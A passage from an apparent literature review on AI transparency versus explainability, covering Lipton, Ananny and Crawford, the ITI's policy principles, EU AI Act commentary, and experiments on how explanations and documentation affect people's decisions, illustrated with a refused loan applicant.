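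Lipton uses "transparency" in a narrower sense than most standards, so his division supports separation less than it first appears to. A model card listing a network's intended uses and error rates would not make the network transparent in his sense, because readers still would not understand its mechanism. Most of what ISO/IEC 12792 classifies as transparency information would therefore fall outside his definition. He also calls the division useful but "not absolute", since some post-hoc methods try to show what a model's parameters do.

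Lipton is wary of both reading a model's weights and relying on post-hoc explanations. The weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who saw only the weight could easily misunderstand it. Post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, like those of admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. Lipton suggests that an explanation meant for contesting decisions should make claims that people could prove false, and give them a way to change the decision if they do.

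Other writers can easily get the hierarchy of these terms wrong. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) credited Lipton with a scheme that placed transparency and interpretability under explainability. They later added a footnote to correct this.

### Seeing a system without understanding it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question an assumption behind much of the debate, that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. One is that access doesn't guarantee understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had full access to the system but could not say exactly where the problem was. Disclosure can also hide information, as when an organisation answers a request for records by printing out everything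 it has.

This supports the premise that documents alone are not enough, but adding explanations would not necessarily satisfy Ananny and Crawford. They object that transparency leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and act on it, and a refused applicant who receives a letter of explanation still has to do most of that work. They would rather look across a system than inside it, which for the loan would mean asking how officers use the score, who can overrule it and whether complaints ever change anything.

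*Transparent to whom?* adds that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. This favours documents. Refused applicants could each receive an accurate letter explaining their refusal and never notice that the lender refuses self-employed people more often than others who repay equally well, but a journalist could quickly notice this from published error rates.

### The industry position and proposed definitions

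The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, supports counting explanation as a form of transparency. ITI's *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022) states that transparency can take many forms, "including explainability, interpretability, and disclosure", and that these terms are not synonyms. ITI uses "disclosure" mainly to mean telling people that they are dealing with AI.

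ITI places explainability under transparency, but takes its definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines transparency separately. ITI's account is not entirely consistent, because it first describes explainability as answering "why" a system made a decision, then suggests that explainability is more about "how" and interpretability more about the cause.

ITI treats explanation as part of transparency and uses this to argue for flexibility. It calls explainability "only one component" of transparency, wants to limit requirements for after-the-fact explanations to high-risk uses, and opposes making companies reveal source code. It argues, reasonably, that source code would not show how a system reached a decision. But if explanation is one of several forms of transparency, a lender might choose another, such as a notice that it uses AI. A loan applicant could therefore gain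 less from this approach than from a separate right to an explanation.

ITI does not go that far. It supports laws that would let people challenge a decision that harmed their fundamental rights and request clear information about it. It also advises lawmakers to decide who the information is for and what that person needs to do with it. Answering those questions would settle many cases without a general definition.

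Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, which they say creates a liability risk that could deter investment. They propose that transparency should cover the other two, but their definitions are not quite consistent with this. Transparency requires that people without a technical background can understand a system's decision processes, while explainability requires only that experts in the relevant field can understand its reasons. An explanation that only a credit analyst could follow would therefore meet their definition of explainability but not of transparency.

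Leue and colleagues propose unified definitions of "explanation" and "explainable system" but not of transparency. They define an explanation as information that helps someone understand a matter, in a given context and with a given goal. The matter can be a whole system, so a model card could qualify as an explanation. Documentation would then be a kind of explanation, which is the opposite of what ITI and Teodorescu and colleagues propose.

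### What experiments have measured

The experiments below test whether explanations and documents help people by comparing those who receive some piece of information with those who don't. None tests whether companies behave differently when a standard counts explanation as transparency, which is the most important question here and one on which there is little evidence.

Explanations have had small and inconsistent effects on people who use AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right unaided and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

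*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.33, so the true effect could be close to zero. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase was on questions the AI got wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

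Whether explanations appear to improve understanding depends on how researchers measure it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people rated their own understanding of all seven chart types higher when they had AI-written explanations. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a randomised trial on recommendations for groups, measured both actual and self-reported understanding and found no significant difference between people who got no explanation, a text, or text with other media. The literature summary in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes that the effects of explanations vary and can even run counter to objective performance. In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, ranges helped people far more than single counterfactuals, which suggests that the form of an explanation may matter as much as having one.

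Fewer experiments have tested disclosure. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), participants rated a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits as more usable than a full report, and the preference was strongest among ordinary people. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The study supports using shorter documents, but it doesn't show that a document can replace an explanation.

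*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two. In its study, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on factual claims, and all could open the documents the AI had used as evidence. Participants overwhelmingly rated that evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Such evidence neither describes the system nor gives a reason for its output. For a loan applicant, the equivalent would be the credit records behind her score, where she would find any late payments that were not hers.

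Most of these participants were using AI advice to make their own decisions, whereas a refused applicant is subject to someone else's. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) is closer to the applicant's case. It showed experts the rules behind a "bad credit" classification and asked whether those rules would enable the person to understand the decision, contest it and check that it was lawful. Experts can identify an obviously useless explanation, but their opinions can't show how many people would win a challenge with a good one. Measuring that would require following real refusals through to review, with some applicants given reasons, some given documents and some given both.
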